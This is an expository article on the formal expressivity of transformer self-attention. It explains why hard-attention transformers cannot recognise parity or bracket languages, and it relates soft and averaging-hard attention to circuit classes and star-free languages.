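# What self-attention can and cannot compute: parity, nested structure and sequence length

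## Self-attention, parity and bracket languages

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into a sequence of vectors, one for each symbol, and computes its output from those vectors. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and it now underlies almost every large language model. Its central operation is self-attention, in which each position receives a weighted average of the vectors at all positions. A transformer performs this operation a fixed number of times, however long the input is.

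Transformers run quickly because hardware can process all the positions at once, but they get no extra steps for a longer input. Several researchers suspected early on that transformers would therefore fail at some easy-looking tasks. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved limits on two such tasks, parity (deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones) and checking that brackets match. Under an idealised "hard" form of attention, no transformer of fixed size solves either task. Under the soft attention of real models, a fixed-size transformer's predictions on parity approach chance as the strings grow.

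Other theorists have since built transformers that compute parity and transformers that match brackets. Most of these results are compatible with Hahn's because the papers define "transformer" differently. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) lists ten ways the definitions can differ, and a change in any of them could in principle reverse a result.

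### What a layer computes

Take an input $x_1 \dots x_n$ whose last symbol is an end marker. The network first replaces each symbol with a vector (its embedding) and adds a second vector that depends only on the position, the positional encoding $p_i$:

$$y_i^{(0)} = \mathrm{emb}(x_i) + p_i$$

Then come $L$ layers, each with $H$ attention heads. In layer $\ell$, a head multiplies the incoming vectors $y_i = y_i^{(\ell-1)}$ by three learned matrices. The results are a query $Qy_i$, a key $Ky_i$ and a value $Vy_i$ at every position. The score $a_{ij}$ measures how well the query at position $i$ fits the key at position $j$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $w_{ij}$ that add up to one, and the head's output $b_i$ is the average of the values under those weights:

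$$a_{ij} = \frac{(Qy_i)\cdot(Ky_j)}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a_{ij})}{\sum_{r=1}^{n}\exp(a_{ir})}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\,Vy_j$$

Here $m$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer adds the outputs of its heads to the old vector, and then applies a small feed-forward network $F$ to each position separately:

$$z_i = y_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} O_h\, b_i^{(h)}, \qquad y_i^{(\ell)} = z_i + F(z_i), \qquad F(z) = B\max(0, Az + c) + c'$$

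The matrices $O_h$, $A$ and $B$ and the vectors $c$ and $c'$ are learned too. The skip connection adds the old vector back in, so that a position's own content is not lost in the averaging. Real models also rescale the vectors around each step (layer normalisation). Many theorists leave this out for simplicity, though the omission can matter. Strobl and colleagues note that Hahn's soft-attention result assumes a small positive constant in the denominator of the rescaling, which keeps the rescaling smooth.

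To get a yes-or-no answer, one takes the final vector at the end marker, $y_n^{(L)}$, and computes a probability from it.

Since $F$ works on one position at a time, positions exchange information only through attention. In each layer, position $i$ receives information from the other $n-1$ positions as $H$ averages of fixed width. Nearly every argument about what transformers can't do depends on how little information such an average can hold.

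Language models add a causal mask, which removes all positions $j > i$ from the sums, so that a prediction depends only on the text so far. The mask also supplies some information about order. Lin and Barcelo (2025) point out in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* that a transformer with neither a mask nor positional encodings gives the same answer for every reordering of its input, so it can't tell "()" from ")(". Parity doesn't depend on order, so its difficulty must have another cause. Vaswani and colleagues built their positional encodings from sines and cosines. Theorists have also used $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$, and the choice often determines whether a construction works.

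A *fixed transformer* has the same $L$, $H$, vector width and learned weights for every $n$.

### Soft, hard and averaging hard attention

The softmax formula is hard to analyse, so theorists often replace it with a cruder one. Suppose the input is 0101, and a head at the last position gives each 1 a score of ln 3 (about 1.10) and each 0 a score of 0. To show the difference, let the value at each position be the position's number.

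| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Score | 0 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | |
| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| Soft weights | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 2.75 |
| Hard weights | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Averaging hard weights | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3 |

Soft attention gives every position some weight. Hard attention copies the value from the highest-scoring position and breaks ties by a fixed rule (here, the leftmost position wins). Averaging hard attention splits the weight equally among the positions tied for the highest score. Multiplying all the scores by four moves the soft output from 2.75 to 2.99, and as the multiplier grows, the output approaches the averaging hard output of 3.

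Hard attention is also called "unique hard" or "leftmost-hard" attention, and averaging hard attention is also called "average-hard" or "saturated" attention.

Now let all four scores be equal and let the values be the bits. Soft and averaging hard attention both return 1/2, the fraction of ones in the string, while hard attention returns 0, the first bit. Unlike a hard attention head, the first two can therefore count roughly, by taking proportions over the whole input.

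Hahn analysed hard attention because studies of trained models had often found heads that put most of their weight on one or a few positions. That is a fair reason to study it, but a theorem about hard attention doesn't necessarily hold for real models. Averaging hard attention also differs from soft attention. Yang and Chiang (2024) noted in *Counting Like Transformers* that soft attention can never give a position a weight of exactly zero, while averaging hard attention can't give unequal weights to the positions it selects. If the scores stay fixed, the total weight that soft attention gives to irrelevant positions grows with length. In a string with a single 1, the head in the example gives that 1 half of the weight at $n = 4$ and about 0.3 per cent at $n = 1{,}000$. To keep the share at one half, the score would have to grow like the logarithm of $n$.

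### Parity and the regular languages

A formal language is a set of strings. Hahn defines PARITY as the set of bit strings with an even number of ones. Strobl and colleagues define it as the set of bit strings with an odd number of ones, but the difference is not substantive because swapping a solver's yes and no answers turns a solver for one language into a solver for the other.

A machine with two states, E (an even number of 1s so far) and O (an odd number so far), can compute parity. It starts in E, switches state on every 1 and stays put on every 0. On 1101 it passes through O, E, E and O, so the count is odd. Languages that a machine with finitely many states can recognise in this way are called *regular*, and they form the simplest level of the usual hierarchy of formal languages. Parity also comes up in logic, where evaluating "not not not true" amounts to working out whether the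 number of nots is odd or even.

The *star-free* languages are the regular languages that a regular expression can describe with union, concatenation and complement ("all strings except these") but without the star, the operator for "repeat any number of times". A language written with a star may still be star-free. For example, the empty string, ab, abab, ababab and so on are exactly the strings of a's and b's that don't begin with b, don't end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb, and this description needs no star. No such description exists for the strings with an even number of a's.

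Counting modulo a number separates the two cases. A regular language is not star-free exactly when repeating some word takes its smallest automaton through a cycle of two or more states. In the parity automaton, repeating the word "1" alternates between the states E and O. Hahn calls parity in some sense the simplest language of this kind, and a model that can't compute it can recognise almost no other regular language outside the star-free class. The exceptions include languages such as the strings of even length, which require counting only positions, so a positional encoding like $(-1)^i$ can provide the answer directly.

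### Brackets as a model of nesting

The Dyck languages are the sets of correctly matched bracket strings, and Dyck-$k$ has $k$ types of bracket. A counter is enough to recognize Dyck-1, which has only round brackets. The counter goes up by one at "(" and down by one at ")", and the string is correct if the counter never drops below zero and finishes at zero. The string "())(" has equal numbers of each bracket but is incorrect because the counter drops below zero at the third symbol.

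Dyck-2 adds square brackets, and counters then accept some invalid strings. In "([)]" the round brackets balance and so do the square ones, but the string is invalid because the two pairs cross. The standard method uses a stack. It pushes each opening bracket onto the stack, and at each closing bracket it checks that the top of the stack has the same type, then removes it. On "([])" the stack goes "(", "([", "(", empty, and the string passes. On "([)]" the top of the stack is "[" when the method reaches ")", so the string fails.

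The pile can grow without limit, so no finite-state machine recognises these languages. They are *context-free*, which means that a grammar can generate them with rules that each replace a single symbol, regardless of the symbols around it. The grammar for Dyck-2 has rules that replace $S$ with $(S)S$, $[S]S$ or nothing.

If nesting is capped at depth $D$, only finitely many stacks of unclosed brackets are possible. For two bracket types and depth 3, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. The bounded-depth Dyck languages are therefore regular, and Strobl and colleagues also classify them as star-free. With a as the opening bracket and b as the closing bracket, *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) gives the expressions (ab)\* for depth 1 and (a(ab)\*b)\* for depth 2. Perhaps surprisingly, bounded-depth brackets are easier than parity under this classification.

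Bracket languages get so much attention because of a theorem that Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved around 1960. It states that every context-free language can be built in two steps from a Dyck language with enough bracket types. The first step discards the strings that fail some finite-state check, and the second replaces each remaining bracket with a fixed, possibly empty, piece of text. For example, keeping only the Dyck-1 strings in which all the opening brackets come first, then replacing "(" with a and ")" with b, gives the language of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Applying the same check to Dyck-2, then replacing both round brackets with a and both square ones with b, gives the even-length palindromes, so "([])" becomes abba. In each case, only matching the brackets requires unbounded memory, since a finite amount is enough for the other two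 steps.

### One bit of state against a fixed stack of layers

A recurrent network updates a state vector at each symbol of the string, $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. One bit of state is enough for parity, because the update only has to flip that bit when the symbol is 1. Changing any single symbol, even the first of a million, therefore flips the final state. Hahn contrasts this sensitivity with soft attention. However, the recurrent network has to take $n$ steps one after another.

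The most obvious way to compute parity with attention is for a head to spread its weight equally over all positions and return $c/n$, where $c$ is the number of ones. The feed-forward network must then map $0/n$, $1/n$, $2/n$ and so on alternately to "even" and "odd", so the graph of its function zigzags $n$ times between 0 and 1. A feed-forward network of the kind above computes a function made of straight pieces. A fixed network has a fixed number of pieces, so beyond some length it has too few to follow the zigzag. Flipping one bit also changes $c/n$ by only $1/n$, which is 0.25 for four symbols and 0.001 for a thousand.

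A second plan is to have the first layer compute the parity of each neighbouring pair, the second combine those results in pairs, and so on. This needs 10 layers for 1,024 symbols and 20 for about a million, so a network with $L$ layers could handle strings of at most $2^L$ symbols.

The two calculations rule out only two approaches. A cleverer use of several heads, several layers or an unusual positional encoding might still work. Whether any such design works depends on the type of attention and on what else the network is allowed to use.

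### One model for every length

For a single length $n$ there are $2^n$ bit strings, and a large enough network can store the answer to each. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) argue in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that an architecture captures a task's structure if one model of finite size solves the task at every length. A lookup table for one length doesn't show this. Strobl and colleagues similarly note that once there is a maximum length, every language is finite, and the distinctions between regular, star-free and context-free languages no longer matter.

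Published constructions cover most of the intermediate positions. Some let the positional encoding depend on $n$. Others let the weights depend on $n$, which would require training a new transformer for each maximum length. A few let the width grow with $n$. This is the most permissive option, because with enough width a single position can collect the entire input and its feed-forward network can do the rest of the computation.

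Numerical precision raises the same issue less obviously. If every number has a fixed number of bits, an equal weight of $1/n$ rounds to zero once $n$ is large enough, and the head can no longer average over the whole string. Many theorists therefore let the number of bits grow in proportion to $\log n$. This is only about 20 bits for a million positions, but the machine still grows slightly with its input, and much of what soft attention can do in theory depends on that growth.

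Strobl and colleagues argue that results about unbounded input lengths matter in practice, even though every real input is finite, because practical length limits keep rising and some of the predicted failures already appear at modest lengths.

### AC0, TC0 and NC1

Circuit complexity, a theory of shallow parallel computation, existed long before transformers. A Boolean circuit takes $n$ bits, passes them through logic gates and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, theorists study families with a separate circuit for each $n$, and they usually require the size to grow no faster than some power of $n$.

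- **AC0** allows constant depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that may take any number of inputs. Checking that a string consists entirely of ones is in AC0, because a single AND gate does it. Parity is not in AC0, a famous result of the early 1980s.
- **TC0** is the same with majority gates added, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1. Deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros is the standard example of something in TC0 but not in AC0.
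- **NC1** allows only gates with at most two inputs, but lets the depth grow like $\log n$. Evaluating a nested formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs is in NC1.

Parity is in TC0. With majority gates, we can build a gate $T_t$ that switches on when the input contains at least $t$ ones. For four bits, the number of ones is odd exactly when $T_1$ is on and $T_2$ is off, or $T_3$ is on and $T_4$ is off. The same pattern works for inputs of any length $n$, using about $n$ such gates and the same depth.

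These classes allow a separate circuit for each input length, so they contain even some sets that no computer program can decide. Strobl and colleagues give the example of sets of strings made only of ones. Each length has only one such string, so the correct answer for it can be wired into the circuit for that length, and any such set, even an undecidable one, has a family of tiny circuits. Allowing separate circuits also makes impossibility results stronger. Parity lies outside AC0 even with a separate circuit for each length, so any transformer that an AC0 family can imitate will also fail on it.

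These classes correspond fairly well to the kinds of attention. In *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) showed that every language a hard attention transformer recognises is in AC0. In *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) proved an upper bound of TC0 for averaging hard attention and showed that it can recognise languages outside AC0. Later work extended the TC0 bound to soft attention with logarithmic precision. These upper bounds only establish what transformers cannot compute, so parity's membership in TC0 does not by itself imply that a transformer can compute it.

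NC1 matters because it contains every regular language. Each symbol acts on the states of the automaton, and the same tournament method combines these actions in pairs in about $\log n$ rounds. Whether TC0 also contains every regular language is an open question, as Lin and Barcelo note. The test case is to decide whether performing a given list of rearrangements of five objects in turn restores their original order. A finite-state machine can do this easily, yet the task is as hard as anything in NC1, so TC0 contains it only if the two classes are equal. Almost everyone believes they differ, but this is unproven, and Altabaa and colleagues still treated it as a conjecture in October 2026. Hahn observed that proving soft attention incapable of evaluating Boolean formulas with perfect accuracy would separate a restricted version of TC0 from NC1, and he settled for a different kind of limit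 on soft attention.

### Recognising, predicting and learning

A different kind of limit concerns prediction. In recognition, the network classifies a complete string as inside or outside the language. A language model instead receives a prefix and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Hahn connects the two for parity with a random source of strings. The source stops with probability $p$ whenever the number of ones so far is even. If it does not stop, it emits a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The end marker can therefore follow only a prefix with an even number of ones, so a good predictor must track parity. In the bracket version, a good predictor must allow "]" but not ")" after "([".

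Predictions are usually scored by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A classifier that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 on every string has perfect accuracy, but its cross-entropy is 0.673, close to the 0.693 of a coin flip. A transformer can thus recognise a language at every length while its margin (the gap between its scores for the right and the wrong answer) shrinks towards zero. A proof that soft attention fails at parity and a construction that computes parity can therefore both be correct. Some authors rule this out by defining a recogniser as a model whose cross-entropy stays below a fixed bound on all strings.

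The results so far concern whether suitable weights exist, not whether training finds them. An impossibility proof covers every setting of the weights, including any that training could reach, but a construction gives only one setting, often a delicate one, and doesn't show that gradient descent will get near it. When Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories with trained networks, predictions that a task would be hard held up much better than predictions that a task would be easy. For example, parity is in TC0, so that bound doesn't rule it out, yet their small transformers couldn't fit even the training examples.

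## Why hard attention fails on parity and brackets

An *input restriction* fixes some symbols of the input in advance and leaves the rest free. Writing a star for each free position, the restriction $*0{*}{*}1$ fixes the second bit to 0 and the fifth to 1, and eight strings match it. Hahn proved a theorem about what restrictions do to a hard attention transformer:

For any hard attention transformer and any number $C$ below 1, there is a constant $c$, independent of the input length $n$, with the following property. For every large enough $n$, we can fix some of the input symbols and leave at least $Cn$ free, so that the output depends on at most $c$ of the free symbols.

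For example, with $C = 0.99$, once 1 per cent of the bits are fixed, the network's output depends on at most $c$ of the others, and $c$ is the same for a billion bits as for a million.

The theorem assumes only that the numbers of layers and heads don't grow with the input, that the input alphabet is finite, and that each head copies from a single position. The weights can be arbitrarily large and the numbers infinitely precise. The feed-forward step can be any function, and the activations needn't be vectors. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method in a setting that allows a different transformer for every input length, with a width that grows. So the usual ways of relaxing the definition of a fixed transformer don't help unless they add layers or heads.

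### One head and one layer

Suppose a transformer with one layer and one head reads four bits and an end marker. It gives its answer at the end marker, so only the head's attention from that position matters. The head's score for a position depends on the position and on the bit there. Suppose the scores are as follows, and the end marker's score is lower than all of them.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
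|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if the bit is 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Score if the bit is 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Position 2 reaches the highest attainable score, 1.4, when its bit is 0. The head then selects position 2 whatever the other bits are. The network therefore gives the same answer for 1011, which has three ones, and for 1010, which has two, so it must be wrong about one of them.

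This argument works for any scores and any input length. If several positions can reach the highest score, we fix the bit at the position that the tie-breaking rule prefers. With $H$ heads at the end marker, fixing $H$ bits is enough. After fixing a bit for one head, we find the highest score that the next head can still reach and fix the bit that produces it.

A head copies from one position, but the whole input can influence which position that is. As Amiri and colleagues explain, a proof therefore can't skip the restriction and argue only that a head reads one position while parity depends on all of them. In the table, if bit 2 is 1, the head selects position 3 if that position holds a 1, otherwise position 1 if that holds a 1, and so on. A single head can even check that a string consists entirely of ones. It gives every 0 a higher score than every 1, so it selects a 0 if there is one,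 and its output depends on all $n$ bits. Any proof about parity has to show that this kind of dependence isn't enough to compute it.

### Removing a layer

With two layers, fixing one bit per head uses too many bits. The second-layer head at the end marker may copy from any position, and the vector there depends on what that position's first-layer heads selected. There are $Hn$ first-layer heads, possibly all with different attention scores, and the string has only $n$ bits to fix.

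Hahn's Depth Reduction Lemma gets by with far fewer fixed bits. It lets one fixed bit serve many heads, and it lets each head keep a choice among a limited number of positions. Call the vectors that enter the first layer *units*. In an ordinary transformer each unit depends on one input bit, but the lemma also covers networks whose units depend on up to $c$ bits each. Suppose that a restriction already leaves at least $Cn$ bits free, and choose any $C'$ below $C$. Then one can fix further bits so that at least $C'n$ remain free and every first-layer activation depends on at most

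$$c\,(2^c k H + 1)$$

input bits, where $k$ is a large number that doesn't depend on $n$. The proof has three stages. As a running example, take the first layer of an ordinary transformer with one head per position, so that $c = 1$ and $H = 1$, and let $k = 3{,}000$.

In the first stage, Hahn removes the bits that feed too many units by fixing their values arbitrarily. There are few such bits, because $n$ units with at most $c$ bits each give at most $cn$ pairs of a unit and a bit that feeds it. If each unit depends on three bits, for instance, at most 1 per cent of the bits can feed more than 300 units. In the running example each bit feeds exactly one unit, so no bits need fixing at this stage.

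The second stage deals with units that matter to many heads. A first-layer head forms its query from the unit at its own position, which has at most $2^c$ possible values (two in the example). For each value, the proof ranks all positions by the highest score they could reach and shortlists $k$ high-ranking ones, skipping any that would leave a listed unit without an input bit of its own. If some unit on the shortlist has the value that gives it its highest score, the head can't select anything ranked below it. Hahn calls such a head *satisfied* for that query, and the aim is to satisfy every head for every query it might form.

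Suppose that one unit is on the shortlists of more than $2^c kH$ unsatisfied heads. The unit has at most $2^c$ values, so at least one of them satisfies more than $kH$ of these heads. We fix the unit's bits to produce that value, redraw the shortlists, and repeat until no unit is on that many shortlists. There are at most $2^c Hn$ combinations of head and query, and each step satisfies more than $kH$ of them, so the process stops after at most $2^c n/k$ steps. In the example it fixes at most $2n/3{,}000$ bits, less than 0.07 per cent of the string.

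The third stage fixes each remaining bit to 0 with probability 1 per cent, fixes it to 1 with probability 1 per cent, and otherwise leaves it free. A head stays unsatisfied for a query only if all 3,000 units on its shortlist miss their best values. Each one misses with probability at most 0.99, so all of them miss with probability at most $0.99^{3000}$, which is less than one in ten trillion.

That isn't quite enough, because the number of heads grows with $n$ while $k$ stays the same, so for long enough strings nearly every random draw leaves some head unsatisfied. The *Lovász Local Lemma* solves this. It states that if every bad event is improbable enough, and each depends on only a few of the others, then there is some chance that none of them happens. The earlier stages ensure this limited dependence. In the example, a head's two shortlists contain at most 6,000 units, and each unit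 is on the shortlists of at most 6,000 unsatisfied heads, so a head shares units with at most 36 million others, however long the string is. This bound grows like $k^2$, while the probability of failure shrinks exponentially in $k$, so a large enough $k$ always works.

So some restriction meets the condition for every head and still leaves nearly 98 per cent of the bits free. Each first-layer activation then depends on its own bit and at most 3,000 others for each of the two possible queries, or at most 6,001 bits in all.

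### From one layer to the whole network

Each first-layer activation now depends on a bounded number of bits, so these activations can be the inputs to a network with one layer fewer. Applying the lemma $L$ times removes all the layers and leaves the final activation at the end marker dependent on a bounded number of bits, which proves the theorem. To keep 90 per cent of the bits free in a three-layer network, each application must keep about 96.5 per cent of the remaining free bits.

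The constants grow very quickly. In the running example, the second round starts with $c = 6{,}001$, so the bound contains the factor $2^{6001}$, which has more than 1,800 digits. For a network with many layers, the proof therefore guarantees failure only at lengths that no real input will ever reach. Hahn stresses that the result is asymptotic and that, for any maximum length, one can build a transformer that makes no mistakes up to that length. The theorem shows that no fixed number of layers and heads works for every length, but it doesn't give the length at which a given network starts to fail.

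The method comes from circuit theory, where Furst, Saxe and Sipser used restrictions in the early 1980s to prove that AC0 circuits can't compute parity. Their argument relies on gates with two possible outputs, so Hahn needed a new one for transformers, whose activations can take any value. Amiri and colleagues later extended Hahn's theorem to any finite alphabet and to causal masks. They also found a single restriction that limits every activation in every layer, while Hahn's theorem covers only the final output. They used this restriction to bound how many intermediate steps a hard attention model must write out.

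### Parity and matched brackets

For large enough $n$, the restriction leaves more than $c$ bits free, so the output ignores at least one of them. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the output, so the network is wrong on one of the two strings. All the strings that match the restriction can be paired this way, so the network is right on exactly half of them.

The half is a fraction of the strings that match the restriction, which may be very rare. If 900 of 1,000 bits are free, only one string in $2^{100}$ matches. So the theorem alone implies that a hard attention transformer can't be right on all strings, but not that it does badly on random ones.

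The proof for Dyck-1 needs an extra step, because a few symbols can make a string invalid whatever the others are. If the restriction fixed the first symbol to ")", for example, the network could ignore the rest of the string and still be right. Hahn prevents this by first fixing the opening fifth of the string to "(" and the final fifth to ")". The Depth Reduction Lemma can start from any restriction that leaves a constant fraction of the symbols free, so it still works on the middle three fifths, where it can fix, say, another tenth of the string.

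We fill the free positions with opening and closing brackets, alternating as far as possible, so that the whole string has equal numbers of each. The nesting depth is $n/5$ when the middle begins, and the brackets fixed by the lemma can't lower it by much more than $n/10$. The depth therefore stays above zero until the closing run, and the string is valid. Reversing one free bracket that doesn't affect the output makes the numbers of opening and closing brackets unequal. The string is then invalid, but the network gives the same answer.

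The impossibility result for Dyck-1 also rules out Dyck-2 and every other Dyck language, because a network that recognised one of them would have to recognise Dyck-1 when given strings of only round brackets. The proof relies on the difficulty of counting and doesn't involve matching different bracket types.

### Languages that escape

Hard attention can recognise some languages that look quite similar to parity. One is $1^*$, the set of strings made only of ones, whose smallest automaton also has two states. The head described above recognises it by finding a 0 if there is one. The theorem still applies to this network, but it doesn't conflict with the network being correct, because fixing one bit to 0 makes both the output and the correct answer constant.

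The strings $a^m b^m$ ($m$ a's followed by $m$ b's) form a non-regular language, but hard attention can recognize it. In Hahn's construction, one head attends to the end marker, whose position gives the length of the string. A later head attends to a b in the first half or an a in the second half, if either exists, and the network accepts if neither does. So again one misplaced letter is enough to reject the string.

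Hard attention can also recognize palindromes, in a similar way. In *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, Hao, Angluin and Frank gave a construction with two layers and one head. The first layer compares each letter with the one at the mirrored position and records whether they differ. In abcca, the outer a's match, but the b in second place is paired with a c. In the second layer, the head at the end marker checks whether any position recorded a mismatch. Palindromes are nested in the sense that the first letter pairs with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. The length alone determines each letter's partner, so positional encodings can point to it, whereas in a general bracket string the partner's position depends on all the brackets in between.

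By Hahn's criterion, hard attention fails on a language if, roughly, fixing a constant fraction of the symbols can't determine whether the string belongs to it. Parity is the extreme case, because the answer is undetermined until every bit is fixed. Majority (deciding whether at least half the bits are ones) also meets the criterion, since fixing a tenth of the bits can't determine the answer. Bracket strings meet it only after both ends of the string are fixed.

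### Hard attention and AC0

Circuit complexity gives a second proof that hard attention transformers can't recognise parity. Hao and colleagues showed that AC0 circuits can simulate these transformers, so every language the transformers recognise is in AC0, and parity is not.

Their proof limits how much information an activation can contain. A hard attention head copies one earlier activation, so a record of where each activation came from can replace the activation itself. The initial record lists a symbol, its position and the length $n$ of the string. In each layer, a position with $H$ heads adds the $H$ records they copied to its own, which multiplies the record's size by $H + 1$. For bit strings of length 1,000, the initial record takes 22 bits: two for the symbol and ten each for the position and the length. With one head, the record grows to 44 bits after the first layer and 88 after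 the second. The original activations may have infinitely many digits, but they can be worked out from the records, whose size grows only in proportion to $\log n$.

A record of $d \log_2 n$ bits has only $n^d$ possible values, so a polynomial-size circuit can contain a lookup table for any function of it. Only the order of the attention scores matters, so integers of similar bit length can replace them. The circuit compares all pairs of scores in parallel. For each position, an AND gate checks that the position's score is at least as high as every other, and a few more layers of gates pick the leftmost position that passes and copy its record. Each transformer layer thus adds a constant number of circuit layers.

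The same bound excludes majority and *equality*, the language of strings with as many zeros as ones, because neither is in AC0. Equality also gives a short proof that Dyck-1 is not in AC0. Reading 0 as "(" and 1 as ")", we can put $n$ opening brackets before a string of length $n$ and $n$ closing brackets after it. The opening brackets stop the depth from falling below zero, so the longer string is in Dyck-1 exactly when the original has equal numbers of both symbols. For example, ")(" becomes the valid string "(()())". An AC0 circuit for Dyck-1 would therefore give one for equality, which does not exist.

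The circuit proof is simpler than Hahn's and covers more languages at once, but it relies on earlier theorems about circuits and can't rule out any language in AC0. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention*, used Hahn's theorem to find a language that is in AC0 but that hard attention can't recognize. They used a known family of AC0 circuits that accept every string with at least two thirds ones and reject every string with at most one third, while strings in between may go either way. If a hard attention transformer accepted exactly the same strings, Hahn's theorem would allow a tenth of the bits to be fixed so that the output depended on only $c$ others. Fixing those $c$ bits too would make the output constant. But setting all the remaining bits to 0 gives a string that the circuits reject, and setting them to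 1 gives one that they accept, so no such transformer exists. Hard attention is therefore strictly weaker than AC0.

This bound does not apply to averaging hard attention. A head can average over any subset of the positions, so the number of possible activations grows exponentially and short records no longer suffice. A head can return the proportion of ones, and comparing it with one half decides majority. Hao and colleagues used this construction and a similar one for Dyck-1, both from earlier work, to show that averaging hard attention can recognise languages outside AC0. They also showed that it can do everything ordinary hard attention can, at least when activations are vectors of rational numbers. Subtracting a tiny amount from each score, in proportion to the position's number, prevents ties, and without ties the two kinds of attention are the same. Barceló and colleagues showed that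 averaging hard attention also recognises parity. Their network counts the ones, then checks whether the count is even using information in the positional encodings about which numbers are even.

Experiments agree with the hard attention theory on parity but not on majority. Small transformers trained by Altabaa and colleagues learned majority and generalized to strings longer than those in training. They failed on parity, as the theory predicts, but they failed even on the training examples, so Altabaa and colleagues suspect an obstacle to training more than a limit on what the architecture can express. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) had argued that hard attention is in some ways the more realistic model, because soft attention can compute parity in theory but trained transformers don't learn it. The majority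 result weakens that argument, since trained heads do use averages.

### Masks, positional encodings and the star-free languages

An AC0 bound gives only an upper limit on what hard attention can do. For some versions, theorists have found exactly which languages it recognises. Which languages these are depends on the mask, the positional encodings and the rule for ties, as a few small regular languages show. Here (ab)\* is the language of strings abab...ab, and the "strict" masks let a position attend only to earlier positions.

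| Version of hard attention | (ab)\* | Dyck-1 with a depth limit of 2 | Strings of even length | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict mask, rightmost position wins ties, no positional encodings | yes | yes | no | no |
| The same, but positions can also attend to themselves | no | no | no | no |
| Strict mask, rightmost position wins ties, periodic positional encodings | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Strict mask, leftmost position wins ties, no positional encodings | no | no | no | no |
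| No mask, any positional encodings | yes | yes | yes | no |

The first row is the central result of Yang and colleagues, that transformers of this type recognise exactly the star-free languages. The proof uses *linear temporal logic*, whose formulas are true or false at each position of a string and can refer to earlier positions. Its main operator is "since". The formula "$\varphi$ since $\psi$" is true at a position if $\psi$ was true at some earlier position and $\varphi$ has been true at every position in between. Logicians had already shown that this logic defines exactly the star-free languages.

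A single head can evaluate "since". It attends to the most recent earlier position where $\psi$ is true or $\varphi$ is false, and outputs whether $\psi$ is true there. If it is, $\varphi$ has been true ever since. The feed-forward network handles "and", "or" and "not", so a transformer can evaluate any formula, using more layers for formulas with more deeply nested operators.

For the converse, Yang and colleagues used the fact that without positional encodings, activations can take only finitely many values. The input layer has one vector for each symbol of the alphabet, and each layer can combine finitely many values in only finitely many ways. So for each value, there is a formula that is true wherever the activation takes that value. Parity isn't star-free, so no such transformer computes it. Matched brackets with a fixed depth limit are star-free, which is why layered constructions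 exist for them.

The strict mask matters because real transformers normally let a position attend to itself. Yang and colleagues showed that without the strict mask, a hard attention network with no positional encodings can't distinguish a symbol from the same symbol repeated. It can't distinguish abab from aabab, so it can't recognize (ab)\* or the bracket languages.

Positional encodings built from sines and cosines with rational frequencies are periodic, so they encode each position modulo some fixed period. With them, masked hard attention recognises exactly the regular languages in AC0, which include the strings of even length but not parity. Barceló and colleagues proved that unmasked hard attention with unrestricted positional encodings also recognises every regular language in AC0. It recognises some non-regular languages too, such as the strings of a's whose length is prime, because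 a positional encoding can mark the primes.

Together with the AC0 bound, this shows that the regular languages unmasked hard attention can recognise are exactly those in AC0. Parity is not in AC0, so no number of layers is enough to recognise it. Depth does matter for some languages within AC0. Yang and colleagues proved that for masked hard attention with rightmost tie-breaking and no positional encodings, every extra layer makes new languages recognisable. In one series of examples, the network must decide whether a string of a's, b's and c's contains a certain number of a's in a row once all the c's are deleted, and longer runs need more layers.

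### The rule for ties

Neither Hahn's theorem nor the AC0 bound depends on which position wins a tie. Hahn notes that the proof works even if the network breaks ties at random. However, *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) showed that the tie-breaking rule makes a large difference with a strict mask and no positional encodings.

When a head gives all earlier positions the same score, it reads the symbol immediately before its own position if ties go to the rightmost position, and the first symbol of the string if they go to the leftmost. With leftmost tie-breaking, no other choice of scores lets the head read the preceding symbol at every position. Rightmost tie-breaking can simulate leftmost with two heads. The first marks every position that has a match somewhere before it, and the second attends to the only unmarked match, which is the leftmost. Leftmost tie-breaking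 is therefore strictly weaker. It recognizes exactly the languages that temporal logic can define with only the operator "somewhere earlier", which exclude (ab)\* and brackets with a depth limit of 1 or more.

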